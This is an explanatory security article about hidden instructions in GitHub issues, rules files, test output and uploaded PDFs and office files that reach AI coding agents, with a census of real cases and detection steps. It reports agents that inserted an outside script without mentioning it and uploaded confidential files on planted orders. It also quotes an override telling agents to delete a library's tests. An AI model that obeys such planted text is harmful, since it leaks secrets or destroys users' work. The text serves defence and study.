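# Hidden instructions in repository text and uploaded files: how they reach AI coding agents and how to guard against them

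## What a coding agent reads and what it can do

An AI coding agent is a language model that reads code and project text and acts on it through tools, such as a shell for running commands or a file reader. Projects on GitHub, where developers store and discuss code, use these agents to sort bug reports, review proposed changes and write code. Much of the text the agents read comes from strangers, who can plant instructions in it. An agent may follow those instructions as if its user or operator had given them, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. A stranger can also put the instructions in a part of the text that the web page does not display but the agent still receives.

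On 29 July 2026, someone opened issue 28575, which looked like an ordinary bug report, in google-gemini/gemini-cli, the repository of Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. It described a crash on startup when an API key contained special characters. The text also included an HTML comment, which GitHub stores but does not display. According to *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026), the comment's writer addressed the project's own agent for spotting duplicate issues, invented a "maintenance verification mode" for it, and told it to use its shell to copy an access token to a place where later steps of the same automated job might print or post it.

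Whoever wrote the hidden text named the right agent and the right tool. According to Nakibly and Babo, such names appear only in a project's workflow definitions, which anyone can open in a public repository, so the writer had almost certainly read them first. The researchers report no sign that Google's agent followed the instructions, but they measured what people post and did not interact with the live system. The hidden text was still there on 10 November, more than three months later.

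### From an issue to a running job

GitHub stores an issue as Markdown, which is plain text with marks for elements such as headings and links. The stored characters are the raw text, and the formatted page a browser shows is the rendered text. People mostly read the rendered text, but most agents get the raw text because the program that fetches it for them doesn't need to format it first.

That program is the harness. A language model only takes in and produces text; the harness assembles the input and carries out the tool calls that the model writes in its output. In Gemini CLI, a component Google calls the core package builds the prompt, sends it to the Gemini model and manages the tools. Some tools run as separate processes, while in-process tools run inside the harness. Others come from an MCP server, a separate program that offers extra tools or data through a shared standard called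 the Model Context Protocol. A harness usually also has permission rules, which list the tool calls to allow, refuse or refer to a person.

On a developer's own machine, a person starts the agent and can watch what it does. In a repository, the agent often runs inside a CI/CD pipeline, which automatically tests, builds and releases software in response to events in the project. A workflow file in the repository defines which event starts a job and what the job does. The job runs on a machine called the runner. Microsoft, whose researchers investigated Anthropic's coding agent in this setting in 2026, describes the runner as a short-lived virtual machine or sometimes a machine that the project hosts itself. Depending on the workflow, the runner may hold the repository token, cloud credentials, and keys for publishing packages and using outside services. These are called the workflow's secrets,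 and the token in issue 28575 was one of them.

In such a setup, an outsider's text can reach the model before any maintainer reads it. According to Google's *Automation and triage processes*, the contributor guide for Gemini CLI, a workflow starts immediately after anyone opens or reopens an issue. A Gemini model compares the title and body with a set of guidelines, and the workflow then applies labels for the area, the kind of issue and the priority. Every hour, another workflow runs the same analysis on open issues that have no labels or still await triage. In *Meet your new AI coding teammate*, Google offers the same arrangement to other projects, with agents that start on new issues or pull requests (proposed changes to the code) and work in the background.

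The guide does not list the duplicate-spotting workflow that issue 28575 targeted, but the software company Elastic has a comparable one called *Duplicate Issue Detector*. It starts when someone opens an issue, has permission to read the repository's contents, and posts a comment if it finds a match. This modest task doesn't require handling a token. But the Gemini CLI repository also has a workflow that publishes a new version of the program every night, so anyone who became able to change the program's code would be close to changing software that other people install.

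### One stream of tokens

Before the model runs, the harness joins the maintainers' instructions, a description of the available tools, and the issue. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes language, and predicts what should come next. The consequence, according to David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt (*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, December 2025).

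A person reading the issue page can see which account posted it, and would probably wonder why a stranger was giving maintenance orders. The harness can pass the same information to the model, put markers around the issue, and warn that everything between them is untrusted. But the markers and the warning are also tokens, and an attacker can write text that resembles them. The invented maintenance mode in issue 28575 was one such attempt to make a stranger's comment look like a message from whoever ran the system. Training and marking can make a model less likely to follow such text, but according to David C, they add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

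Riley Goodside showed that a sentence submitted for translation could make GPT-3 abandon the translation. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. In Goodside's example, the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced an indirect form, in which the attacker leaves instructions where the model will retrieve them, without touching the victim's system. They found that web page text that users couldn't see still affected Microsoft's Bing Chat, and they named code repositories as a route to code-completion models.

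The name alludes to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for something else, such as a username. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the value to the database separately, so the database never treats the value as a command. Willison at first hoped for a similar separation in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. In April 2023 he added a note to his post saying this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how current models work. David C came to much the same view more than two years later.

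A model won't necessarily follow the instructions it finds. When Nakibly and Babo gave issue 28575 to five recent models offline, with mock tools, none carried out the request. But a model that refuses once may comply another time, so a refusal doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that a parameterised query gives against SQL injection.

### Who writes and whose agent reads

Nakibly and Babo define an attack by its victim. Hidden text in a repository is an attack if it is meant to make another party's agent act against that party's interests. By this definition, an outsider who tells a project's triage agent to skip a security check is attacking the project, but a project that uses nearly the same wording to tell its own agent to skip an issue is only configuring it.

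The likely victim depends on where the text sits. Anyone with a GitHub account can write an issue, and the agents that read it mostly belong to the maintainers. Some label and deduplicate issues, while others review pull requests, run inside the pipeline with a shell, or write the code requested in an issue. Maintainers write the README, a repository's introductory page, and the agents that read it belong to visitors, such as a developer who has asked an assistant to install the project. An attack in a README therefore requires a maintainer willing to target the project's own users. The README of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, for example, contained hidden instructions for any coding agent to run the entire download and training sequence without asking its user for confirmation.

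Anyone securing an agent needs to know whose words it will receive, and the account name doesn't always show this. One account filed the same bait issue in eleven of its own repositories, requiring any agent that took up the work to star, follow and copy the owner's projects first. The repository owner was the attacker, and the agents at risk belonged to people who came to help. The owner of Kings_Herald, a small bot for the chat service Discord, had the bot turn users' feature requests into GitHub issues, which a coding agent then implemented. One request included a hidden instruction to give its author a million points whenever someone used the new command, and to conceal this from reviewers. The bot filed the issue, but a Discord user wrote the words. Such cases are rare (Nakibly and Babo's census of GitHub found roughly one attack in 3.3 million items), but a project that lets an agent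 read issues has to allow for them.

Attacks on a maintainer's agent follow an old pattern in computer security called the confused deputy, in which a privileged program uses its own privileges on behalf of an unprivileged party. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* named the problem in 1988, with a story from a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, because it kept usage statistics there. It also let each user name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

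The user in this story broke none of the compiler's rules, just as a stranger who files an issue breaks none of GitHub's. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and could not keep them apart. He also noticed that the code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong only when they added the licence. Something similar can happen to a triage agent. While the agent can only apply labels, an outsider who plants an instruction can cause a wrong label at most. Once somebody gives the same job a shell and a powerful token, the workflow becomes dangerous even if the prompt hasn't changed.

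The comparison is weaker when it comes to the fix. Hardy wanted the compiler to hold a separate reference for each file, which would both identify the file and carry the authority to write to it. The compiler would then write the user's output using only the user's authority. Ordinary code can keep two such references apart, but a model that has read the maintainers' rules and a stranger's comment in one sequence cannot be relied on to do the same, which is why David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". The separation has to come from outside the model. David C passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an agent reading issue 28575 would have had the powers of a stranger with a GitHub account, who cannot see the project's token.

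### What an attack needs

A hidden instruction does harm only when it reaches the model, the model follows it, and the agent has the tools or permissions to carry it out.

The text in issue 28575 very probably reached a model, since triage agents receive the whole body of an issue right after someone opens it. It is harder to judge whether the model followed the instructions. The offline test is somewhat reassuring, but each model gave only one response, and the researchers wrote their own approximation of the project's prompt. A different model in the real harness might have behaved differently.

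The payload (the instruction that the attacker wants the agent to follow) needed a shell and a token that the shell could access. It left the token on the runner, so exfiltration, which means moving secret data to a place where the attacker can read it, still depended on a later step that printed or posted the token. That dependency is not a reliable safeguard for maintainers. Pillar Security's *My agentic trust issues* describes a full chain in the same repository, from a public issue through the triage agent to the workflow's secrets, and then to a token with full write access.

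Maintainers have the most control over this last condition because they decide which tools and secrets a job receives. David C suggests assessing it by assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. Microsoft similarly recommends the Agents Rule of Two, which says a workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. The rule does not rely on the model's judgment. A sandbox, an operating-system boundary that limits what a process can reach, also helps if it covers every tool and not just the shell.

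Removing the agent's shell access does not stop every attack either. Issue 28574, opened in the same repository on the same day as issue 28575, contained hidden text meant to forge the triage agent's verdict. This kind of attack requires no secrets or commands and can work whenever a later workflow step or a busy maintainer treats the agent's answer as a decision.

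## Finding repository text that reviewers do not see

The instructions in issues 28574 and 28575 were in HTML comments, so a maintainer reading the two pages on GitHub could not have seen them. Finding such text requires comparing what the agent receives with what a person sees. What a person sees depends on the hiding technique and the program that displays the text, so a passage hidden on one site may be visible on another.

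### How text disappears from view

GitHub stores HTML comments without displaying them. They suit an attacker because they need no special characters or styling, and because many already contain harmless text, such as maintainers' instructions for filling in an issue form or records stored by bots.

Whether a comment reaches the model depends on the harness. GitHub removes HTML comments from issues and pull request comments before passing the text to Copilot cloud agent, which works on assigned coding tasks. Copilot Chat did not have this protection when Omer Mayraz of Legit Security examined it. According to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories*, he combined hidden comments with a way around a browser security policy and leaked cloud keys from private repositories. A maintainer therefore has to find out what each agent receives, even when two agents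 come from the same company.

Attackers can also hide text with Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, because some of its characters have no visible shape. Tag characters correspond to basic English letters and punctuation, so an attacker can spell out a message with them. Zero-width characters, which normally control how letters join, can encode a message. Bidirectional controls, meant for mixing scripts such as Arabic and English, can make a line appear in a different order from how a program processes it.

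These characters are invisible in any program that doesn't specifically check for them. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) introduced a warning on files that contain bidirectional controls, and GitHub (2025) added one for hidden Unicode text in general. Both recommend opening the file in an editor that reveals hidden characters, such as Visual Studio Code, and the later one also recommends checking whether the characters are necessary.

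Two other techniques depend on where a person reads the text. GitHub displays equations written in LaTeX, a notation that lets the writer make text the same colour as the page. White text is presumably visible to anyone using a dark background. CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, can hide an element or shrink its letters to nothing. GitHub strips this styling, so the words appear on its own page. Package registries, documentation sites and the preview panes of code editors may keep the styling when they display the same README, which would hide the words from their readers.

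Nakibly and Babo examined the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories to learn which hiding techniques people use. They found HTML comments in 88,983 of them, text hidden with CSS in 14,275, invisible Unicode characters in 1,777 and LaTeX text coloured to match the background in 29. Most of this text had nothing to do with AI. Of the 107 repositories whose READMEs contained hidden text for AI agents, 105 used HTML comments.

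The researchers also decoded every invisible Unicode passage by hand. Nearly all were emoji, the ordinary spelling of Persian and Arabic, or leftovers from copying and pasting. Only one contained an instruction for an agent reading the README, which asked it to praise a certain contributor's work and keep the request confidential. A scanner that flags every invisible character would therefore mostly flag emoji.

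### Test output that a terminal erases

Hidden text can also come from a program's output. Programs can print control codes that change the colour of text, move the cursor or erase a line in the terminal, the text window in which developers run them. On 25 May 2026, Johannes Link released version 1.10.0 of jqwik, his library for testing Java programs, with seven new lines of code in the part that runs the tests. According to the blog post *protestware for coding agents* (2026), the new code prints an instruction to disregard previous instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code, then prints control codes that erase the line.

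The sentence vanishes from a terminal before anyone can read it. A build log, an editor's test panel or an agent's tool output stores the characters without carrying out the codes, so the sentence stays. An agent reads a test library's output when a developer asks it to fix a failing build.

Ramon Batllet, a Java developer, noticed the odd line in his build logs two days after the release, when a bot had updated the library for him. He decompiled the released file, found the print calls and opened an issue. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code flagged the instruction on the first test run, refused to follow it and traced it to the library. Jacobs's *A Java library just tried to trick AI coding agents* describes no agent that deleted anything, although according to its full headline the trick almost worked.

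Ordinary security scanners were unlikely to catch this because they check for signs such as unexpected network connections, file changes or scrambled code, and jqwik only printed 68 characters of plain English. A check of the package's origin would also have passed, because the legitimate maintainer had released it through the normal build. Link left the source code visible and named the new method after the coding agents it addressed, but few projects spend much time reviewing a small update to a test library.

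Link considers generative AI unethical and called the sentence in jqwik "openly communicated resistance". Snyk accepts that he was protesting and doesn't call it a real attack, but warns that a malicious actor would hide commands in the same way. Batllet objected that the harm would fall on the person whose work the agent destroyed. Nakibly and Babo define an attack by its victim rather than its motive, so under their definition the sentence was an attack on the library's users.

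Version 1.10.1 still includes a message to coding agents, but the message only tells them not to use the library and to ignore its test results, and it is hidden only if someone turns that option on. Snyk recommends checking for the earlier version by searching a project's dependency lists for 1.10.0 and its logs for the hidden sentence or stray erase codes. The logs must be stored ones, because a rerun in a terminal would erase the sentence. As *protestware for coding agents* points out, a dependency can reach an agent through many other texts, including error messages, deprecation warnings and the description in a package registry.

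### Rules files

Reviewers should pay particular attention to rules files, which developers use to give an agent coding standards or explain a project's structure. Developers often share these files with other projects. An attacker who hides text in a rules file has less work to do than one who writes in an issue, because the agent is supposed to follow the file's instructions.

*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes an attack that Pillar Security calls the Rules File Backdoor. Karliner's team wrote a rules file for Cursor, an AI code editor, that appeared to contain harmless advice about web pages. The file also contained instructions in invisible Unicode characters to add a script from an outside site, supposedly as a security requirement, and not to mention it. When the team asked Cursor for a simple web page, the agent included the script and did not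 mention it in its reply. The team demonstrated the same approach with GitHub Copilot.

The attack had to get past a reviewer approving the rules file and a developer accepting the generated code. The review failed because GitHub's pull request page did not show the hidden characters. The developer could still see the script in the generated file, but it was easier to overlook because the agent did not mention it. Once a project had accepted the rules file, it would affect later sessions by everyone on the team, and copies of the repository would often include it.

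Cursor told Pillar Security that users were responsible for the risk, and repeated this after a second, more detailed report. GitHub first replied that users are responsible for reviewing Copilot's suggestions, then introduced its warning about hidden Unicode on 1 May 2025. Karliner shows that the attack can work but gives no success rate, and the vendors may have changed their products since then. It is still sensible to follow his main recommendation, which is for reviewers to check a rules file as carefully as executable code and look for invisible characters before approving it.

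### A search in seven steps

Nakibly and Babo's census is a useful model for a systematic search, which a single project can do on a much smaller scale. They collected every public issue and pull request created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95 million items. To cover comments and earlier months, they added roughly 47.6 million items from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub events. In total, they searched 142.7 million items.

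The search begins with the raw text, which programs can request directly from GitHub. Copying from the page in a browser would lose the very part that matters. A project that runs its own agent can do even better by recording what the harness actually sends to the model. (PDFs and office files have hiding places of their own and need separate tools.)

The second step extracts everything the page doesn't display. For issues, pull requests and comments, the researchers extracted only HTML comments and ignored fragments of fewer than four characters. The third step excludes code blocks, where developers often put HTML comments to show others how to write them. GitHub displays everything in a code block literally, so readers can see those comments.

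Next, the search removes the markers that well-known bots leave, such as records of a completed review or a link to a preview. The researchers also skipped everything known bot accounts posted. This is reasonable for a census, but a project should be more careful about skipping bot posts, because a bot can pass on a stranger's words, as the Discord bot in Kings_Herald did.

None of these steps requires a language model. The researchers' program processed about 4,300 items per second on a laptop-class machine, a rate at which the entire collection would take around nine hours. It found hidden text in 4,902,477 items, or 3.4 per cent of the collection.

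The fifth step is to compare the hidden text with the repository's templates. GitHub copies a template into each new issue or pull request, including any HTML comments in it. Anyone who skips this comparison will attribute the maintainers' text to contributors and count it again each time someone opens a pull request. A project should make the comparison early because it has only a few templates to check. Nakibly and Babo made it after the classification, when they had fewer repositories left to examine.

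Because templates change, they fetched every version of each one since August 2025. After standardising case, punctuation and spacing, they counted two texts as a match if they were equal, if one contained the other and the shorter was at least half as long as the longer, or if they shared at least 85 per cent of their combined distinct words. These tolerances work for counting, but exact matching is safer for a filter that decides what an agent may read, because a loose match could accept a template that someone has altered.

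The researchers didn't discard text just because it was repeated. A repeated instruction may be a template, but it may also be part of a campaign, like the bait issue that one account filed in eleven repositories.

The sixth step is classification. A fast model read the title and hidden text of each item and flagged 34,448 that might address an AI agent, including doubtful cases. A stronger model then rechecked these with more context, such as the repository's name, and kept 13,141. The template check removed 7,890 of them, leaving 5,251.

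The classifiers were reading possible attacks, so the researchers marked the hidden text as data and told the models never to follow it. David C warned that such markings can fail, but a model that only returns a label can at worst return the wrong one. The model should have no tools while it classifies the text.

Finally, people reviewed all 5,251 items. They looked at the visible text, the repository and, where necessary, the code that would read a hidden marker. They excluded owners' tests of their own agents, and harmless security tests that were labeled as tests. But if an item contained instructions for the agent to run commands, a label alone was not enough to exclude it, because anyone can add one. The review left 2,281 findings, of which 43 were attacks.

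### Why the automatic labels needed checking

Searching for typical phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions, would be much simpler, but it can return mostly false matches. Nakibly and Babo searched one month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, 123 matches remained, and 116 of those were false. Of the false matches, 53 were ordinary English, 29 were vulnerability reports or discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 were tests of programs designed to detect attacks. Most of the others were anti-AI notices, checklists and games.

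Searching GitHub for phrases common in prompt injections returns many false positives, because far more people write about prompt injection than attempt it, and both groups use the same words. A phrase list also misses attacks in other languages or with unfamiliar wording. Searching for concealed text avoids these problems, but it can't find attacks written in plain sight.

The language models narrowed down the collection better than the phrase list did, but their attack label was unreliable. After the template check, 1,019 items had that label, and the reviewers confirmed only 32. Of the rest, they judged 830 to be no finding, 101 to be instructions that projects had written for their own agents, and 56 to be defensive notes or instructions about style and content.

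The errors arose partly because the models judged the hidden text with little context. It is often impossible to tell from wording alone whether a text is a maintainer's instruction to the project's own agent or an attack. The models also missed some attacks. The other 11 of the 43 were labeled as content steering until a person reviewed them.

Because real attacks were so rare in the collection, even a low error rate produced mostly false alarms. The models wrongly labelled only about one in 5,000 items with hidden text as attacks, but those 987 errors amounted to about 31 false alarms for each attack they labelled correctly. A maintainer who relied on the label alone would mostly have investigated harmless comments, and would have missed a quarter of the attacks the reviewers eventually found.

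The manual labels involve judgment too. A second reviewer independently labelled 243 items, including all 43 attacks, and the reviewers settled their disagreements through discussion. They did not report how often they had agreed before the discussion, but they published a reason for each label, so other people can check the decisions.

### What people use hidden text for

Only 2 per cent of the findings were attacks. Nakibly and Babo sorted the rest into three other uses. On 10 November 2026, they checked how much of the text was still there.

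| Use | Findings | Where most of it was | Still intact on 10 November |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| A project coordinating its own agents | 1,519 | Issues and comments | 195 of 200 sampled |
| Content override | 374 | Pull requests | 337 of 374 |
| Defence | 345 | Pull requests | 329 of 345 |
| Attack | 43 | Issues | 34 of 43 |

The largest group came from projects that use hidden comments to coordinate their own agents. In a project called aidevops, for example, several agents may try to take the same task. Each posts a hidden claim, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the agent that claimed the task first gets it. In other projects, a maintainer or an automated workflow leaves hidden instructions for the project's AI reviewer.

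Content override means steering what an agent writes. About 40 per cent of these findings set the language, tone or format of a team's own AI reviewer, and 43 findings only asked it to write in Japanese. Some were less transparent. One pull request in pandas-stubs included a long plan for AI agents under a heading that called it invisible to human reviewers. The plan was harmless, but people and agents reviewing the pull request saw different text. A few projects also asked agents to add promotional text to files, and one asked them to do so even when working on other projects.

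Defensive text restricts what a contributor's agent may do or helps maintainers recognise the agent. The OpenHands projects tell agents not to edit the part of a pull request where a person vouches for the testing. The fleet project asks agents to name their tool and model, and the agent did so in the pull request that the researchers examined. Only about 4 per cent of the defensive findings from the June to September collection were traps meant to make an agent reveal itself, for instance by adding robot emojis to a title.

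### What the attackers wanted

The most common goal was to steal an agent's credentials. Nineteen of the 43 attacks tried this, including two issues in OpenAI's codex repository that targeted its labelling agent. Sixteen tried to make the agent do some other job for the attacker, but eleven of those were the bait issues from a single account, so the count is a poor measure of how many people do this.

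The remaining eight were attempts to forge an agent's verdict. An issue in Microsoft's agent-framework contained a note claiming that someone had already reviewed the issue and telling the triage agent to report that it had passed. In a repository for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, three issues contained fake triage instructions to change the labels on a different pull request. If this kind of attack works, the agent that should block untrusted input lets it through.

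More than half of the attacks (24) targeted a particular agent that the project ran, usually one that sorted issues. Nineteen were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, all of which adopted such agents early and in public. Nine named the target's own tools or output fields. The typical attack placed the hidden text after a believable bug report or a small correction, so a maintainer would have had little reason to delete the issue.

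Some of the attackers may have been security researchers. Six attacks tried to send data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works, and several of the targeted projects pay rewards for reported flaws. The 35 accounts that still existed had a median age of 2.8 years, which suggests they weren't disposable. Even if researchers were behind these attacks, the projects were still at risk, because those services can receive real secrets.

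Nakibly and Babo found four more attacks in READMEs, but these were copies of two texts, each of which appeared in two copies of a repository. One was the LLaVA-OneVision instruction to run everything without asking. In the other, the project's lead developer had hidden an encoded instruction for language models to buy a digital token. To see whether attackers prefer obscure places, the researchers also scanned the READMEs of 250,000 repositories that were only days old and found no attacks.

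Hidden text for agents became much more common during the census, but attacks did not. The researchers counted 7.0 findings per million new issues and pull requests in June 2026 and 15.4 in September. Nearly all of the increase came from projects coordinating their own agents, where the rate rose from 1.9 to 10.1 and the number of projects from 11 to 69. The other three uses together were at about 5 per million in both June and September, with a temporary rise in August. There were 15 attacks in June (including the eleven bait issues), 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September.

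Most attacks stayed online. Of the nine that had disappeared or changed by 10 November, one had been edited and seven were bait issues that disappeared when their owner removed the repositories. Only one attacked project, Microsoft's wassette, had removed the attack. Two attacks on OpenAI's codex repository from early April were still intact after seven months. Closing an issue doesn't remove its text, so an agent that searches old issues for duplicates or background can still read the instruction. To prevent this, a project has to delete or edit the text.

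### Markers that anyone can type

The growing use of hidden comments for coordination creates its own weakness, because the markers are ordinary text in public threads and anyone who can comment can copy one from an earlier thread. If an agent or script checks only the wording, it will treat the copy like the original. A copied claim in aidevops, for example, might keep the real agents away from a task, and a forged approval could do more damage.

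In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that recorded an approval, permission to merge or a skipped check. They didn't examine whether the programs that read these markers also check who posted them, so it is unclear how many could be forged successfully. They also didn't find an attack that copied a project's real marker. The false note in agent-framework used a format that the note's author had made up.

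The remedy is to check the author before acting on the marker. GitHub supplies each author's relationship to the repository along with the text, and a project can also keep a list of trusted accounts. Ordinary code should make this check rather than an AI model, because a model might act on a comment that merely claims to come from a maintainer. In 986 of the findings, an AI model read the marker as an instruction. GitHub's author labels can be ambiguous, because organisation members who keep their membership private appear as contributors, the same label that outsiders receive once the project has accepted their work.

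Nakibly and Babo recommend against using hidden comments for approvals. A label or check status that only maintainers can set also records approval, and everyone can see it. Removing all hidden text before an agent reads it would also stop forged markers, but it would disable real markers, reviewer settings and defensive notes.

### What the census could not count

The total of 43 is a minimum. Nakibly and Babo counted only hidden text, so they left out attacks in titles or in the visible part of an issue. They also didn't search code, commit messages or agent instruction files, so their results would not have included the Rules File Backdoor or the sentence in jqwik. Manual review corrected false alarms but could not recover attacks that the classifiers had missed.

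The study's coverage of comments was limited. The complete collection from June to September contained only new issues and pull requests. Comments came from GH Archive, which in August 2026 held roughly 2 per cent of the issues that the researchers had collected themselves. Finding no attacks in comments is therefore weak evidence that none exist. The gap also affects the count of coordination markers, almost half of which were in comments even in this small sample.

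The evidence on invisible Unicode is also limited. All 2,281 findings used HTML comments because the researchers looked for nothing else in issues, pull requests and comments. They argue that this misses little because most hidden text in READMEs was also in HTML comments. But maintainers write READMEs, while outsiders write most attacks in issues, and the two groups may hide text differently. The security company Aikido found malicious code hidden with invisible characters in several JavaScript repositories on GitHub, in commits that otherwise contained normal updates to documentation and version numbers. That code was not aimed at AI agents, but it was in places the census did not search. A project can check these places itself by scanning its code, commit messages and rules files for invisible characters whenever someone proposes a change.

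## Checking uploaded files for text that only the model receives

A project can search its Markdown for hidden text fairly easily because the model usually receives the characters as stored. PDFs, office documents and images need conversion first, and the converter may pass on text that a person opening the file would never see, or leave out text that the person would see. Someone who attaches a specification to a coding task and checks it in a PDF viewer may therefore have checked different text from what the agent will use.

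### From upload to context

Software first parses the file to work out its internal structure. A Word document, for example, is a ZIP archive of linked files that store the main text, footers, comments and styling separately. An extractor then collects the text, or a renderer draws each page as an image for a model that can process pictures. Finally, the harness inserts the text or images into the context, which is everything the model receives for the task.

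*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) explains that extracting text from a file involves choosing which parts to read, whether to apply display rules such as number formats, and how to turn a two-dimensional page into a single sequence of text. Most extractors ignore colour, size and position, so a white sentence on a white page comes out as ordinary text. Once it is in the context, the model has no way to tell that people couldn't see it.

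Converting pages to images avoids most of these problems, but text extraction is more common, and Li estimates that it is about a hundred times cheaper. Some products may use both. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) tested Google's Gemini web chat with PDFs containing 25 kinds of mismatch between the page and the extracted text. None affected Gemini's answers in documents of 1, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 did when the researchers padded the documents to 120 pages. The service probably switched from images to text for long documents without telling the user.

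Coding agents usually choose their own tools for opening a file, so how they read it can change from one run to the next. In October 2026, Li gave four agents a compliance report in which hidden text claimed a security certification. GitHub Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex reported the false certification in all ten trials, Claude Code in two and Google's Antigravity in none. Copilot and Codex relied on standard extraction, while Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked the file and inspected its parts. Even with this inspection, Antigravity missed a safety limit in a page footer every time, and Claude Code always misreported a spreadsheet total.

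The model's name is a poor guide to how a product handles uploaded files. Across five kinds of attack, Claude's chat assistant gave the false reading in 80 per cent of trials and Claude Code in 24 per cent. Li used only a few documents for each attack, and vendors can change how they process files, so the exact rates matter less than the difference between products from the same company.

### Text layers in PDFs

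A PDF page consists of drawing instructions that place characters at particular positions. The font determines what shape appears for each character, and a separate table in the font can determine which letter an extractor returns. This extractable text, often called the text layer, lets readers search a document, copy from it or use a screen reader. The PDF standard doesn't require the text layer to match the visible page.

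The simplest way to exploit this is to add text that doesn't show in the viewer, for instance in white, beyond the edge of the page or behind a picture. PDF also has a rendering mode that makes text invisible. Many extractors return the hidden text anyway, because they read the drawing instructions without working out what would be visible.

An attacker can also leave the page fully visible and change what the extractor returns. Altering the font's table can make the extractor return a different word from the one on the page. An accessibility feature that lets an author supply replacement text for a passage can have a similar effect. In Liu and Ming's example, the page shows "SAFE" and the replacement is "FRAUD". A scanner for invisible text would miss both techniques because the word on the page is visible.

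The researchers tested 16 PDF tools, ten that could both display a page and extract its text and six that could only extract text. All ten had mismatches, from 9 of the 25 kinds in Adobe Acrobat to 22 in Pdfium, an open-source library. The altered font table affected seven of the ten and all six text-only tools. The replacement feature affected five of the ten and none of the six, because those six ignored it.

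Built-in filters catch only some hidden text. OpenDataLoader, the one extractor in the test that advertises protection against hidden prompts, removed near-zero-size text and hidden layers but let through several other kinds of invisible text. The Kimi K2.6 service mostly suppressed hidden paragraphs but often accepted a few hidden characters added to a visible line. A vendor's claim to filter hidden text therefore needs testing against the techniques a project's maintainers are worried about.

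Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, ran a much smaller test with two PDFs of an algebra quiz. The PDFs looked identical, with five problems and an optional challenge, but the second one's text layer also contained a sixth problem and several stranger additions, such as requests for the AI to identify itself and to produce a cryptographic signature. Howard gave each file to Claude and Codex in a fresh session and asked for a complete answer sheet.

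Both assistants solved the hidden problem correctly. Claude noted that the problem appeared only in the text layer and said it had included it for completeness. Codex solved it despite writing that it treated notes addressed to AI as document content rather than instructions. Neither assistant visibly complied with the requests for identification or a signature.

Howard ran each assistant once per file, so the experiment produced only four answer sheets, too few to estimate a failure rate. He also didn't know how either product had processed the PDFs. The result is still useful because the assistants refused the hidden text that looked like an order but accepted the hidden text that looked like part of the quiz. A coding agent might well accept an extra requirement hidden in a software specification for the same reason.

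### Hidden and missing text in office files

Li put unique marker words in different parts of Word, Excel and PowerPoint files and ran ten popular extractors on them. In 19 places, at least one extractor returned text that a person wouldn't see in the normal view, including hidden Word text, hidden spreadsheet rows, speaker notes and text beyond the edge of a slide. In another 12 places, at least one extractor dropped visible text, such as a footer, footnote or text box.

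Dropped text can be as harmful as added text. Li gives the example of a manual whose footer states a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi. An extractor that reads only the main body misses this limit, so the model's summary can be accurate but omit the most important fact. In spreadsheets, the value a cell displays can also differ from the value it stores. Excel showed one total as $1,000 when the cell contained 1,000,000, and six of the seven extractors returned the larger number.

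Metadata also needs checking. Office files can contain document properties, names for shapes and spreadsheet ranges, and alternative text describing images for people who can't see them. Readers don't normally see any of this, but markitdown, a popular converter, returned shape names and alternative text from slides. Metadata in some image files can also reach the model. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for injected instructions in web content, uses a pipeline that reads the title and description fields of SVG files, a text-based image format, and passes them to the model.

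To check that extraction caused the wrong answers, Li gave three models either the misleading extracted text or text from a clean version of the same document. Across four kinds of attack, the models gave the false answer in every trial with the misleading text and the correct answer in every trial with the clean text. Better reasoning doesn't help much when the evidence is already wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, added up the inflated spreadsheet items and concluded that the inflated total was right.

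Li's files contained false claims but no instructions. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a January 2026 report by the security company PromptArmor, shows what can happen when a Word file also contains instructions. Anthropic had released a preview of Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, two days earlier. In the demonstration, a user connected a folder of confidential property files and uploaded a document presented as a Skill, a file of reusable instructions for Claude. It also contained tiny white text that the user had almost no chance of noticing.

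When the user asked Cowork to analyse the folder using the Skill, Claude followed the hidden text and uploaded a loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account. The file included financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. Cowork never asked for approval. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, for this demonstration, but a separate test with a malicious integration guide also succeeded against Opus 4.5. The report gives no success rate for either test.

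The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already found the weakness in Claude's chat product and reported it to Anthropic on 25 October 2025, according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. Anthropic closed his report within an hour as out of scope, then said five days later that this had been a mistake. After PromptArmor's demonstration, TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that the company was updating Cowork's virtual machine.

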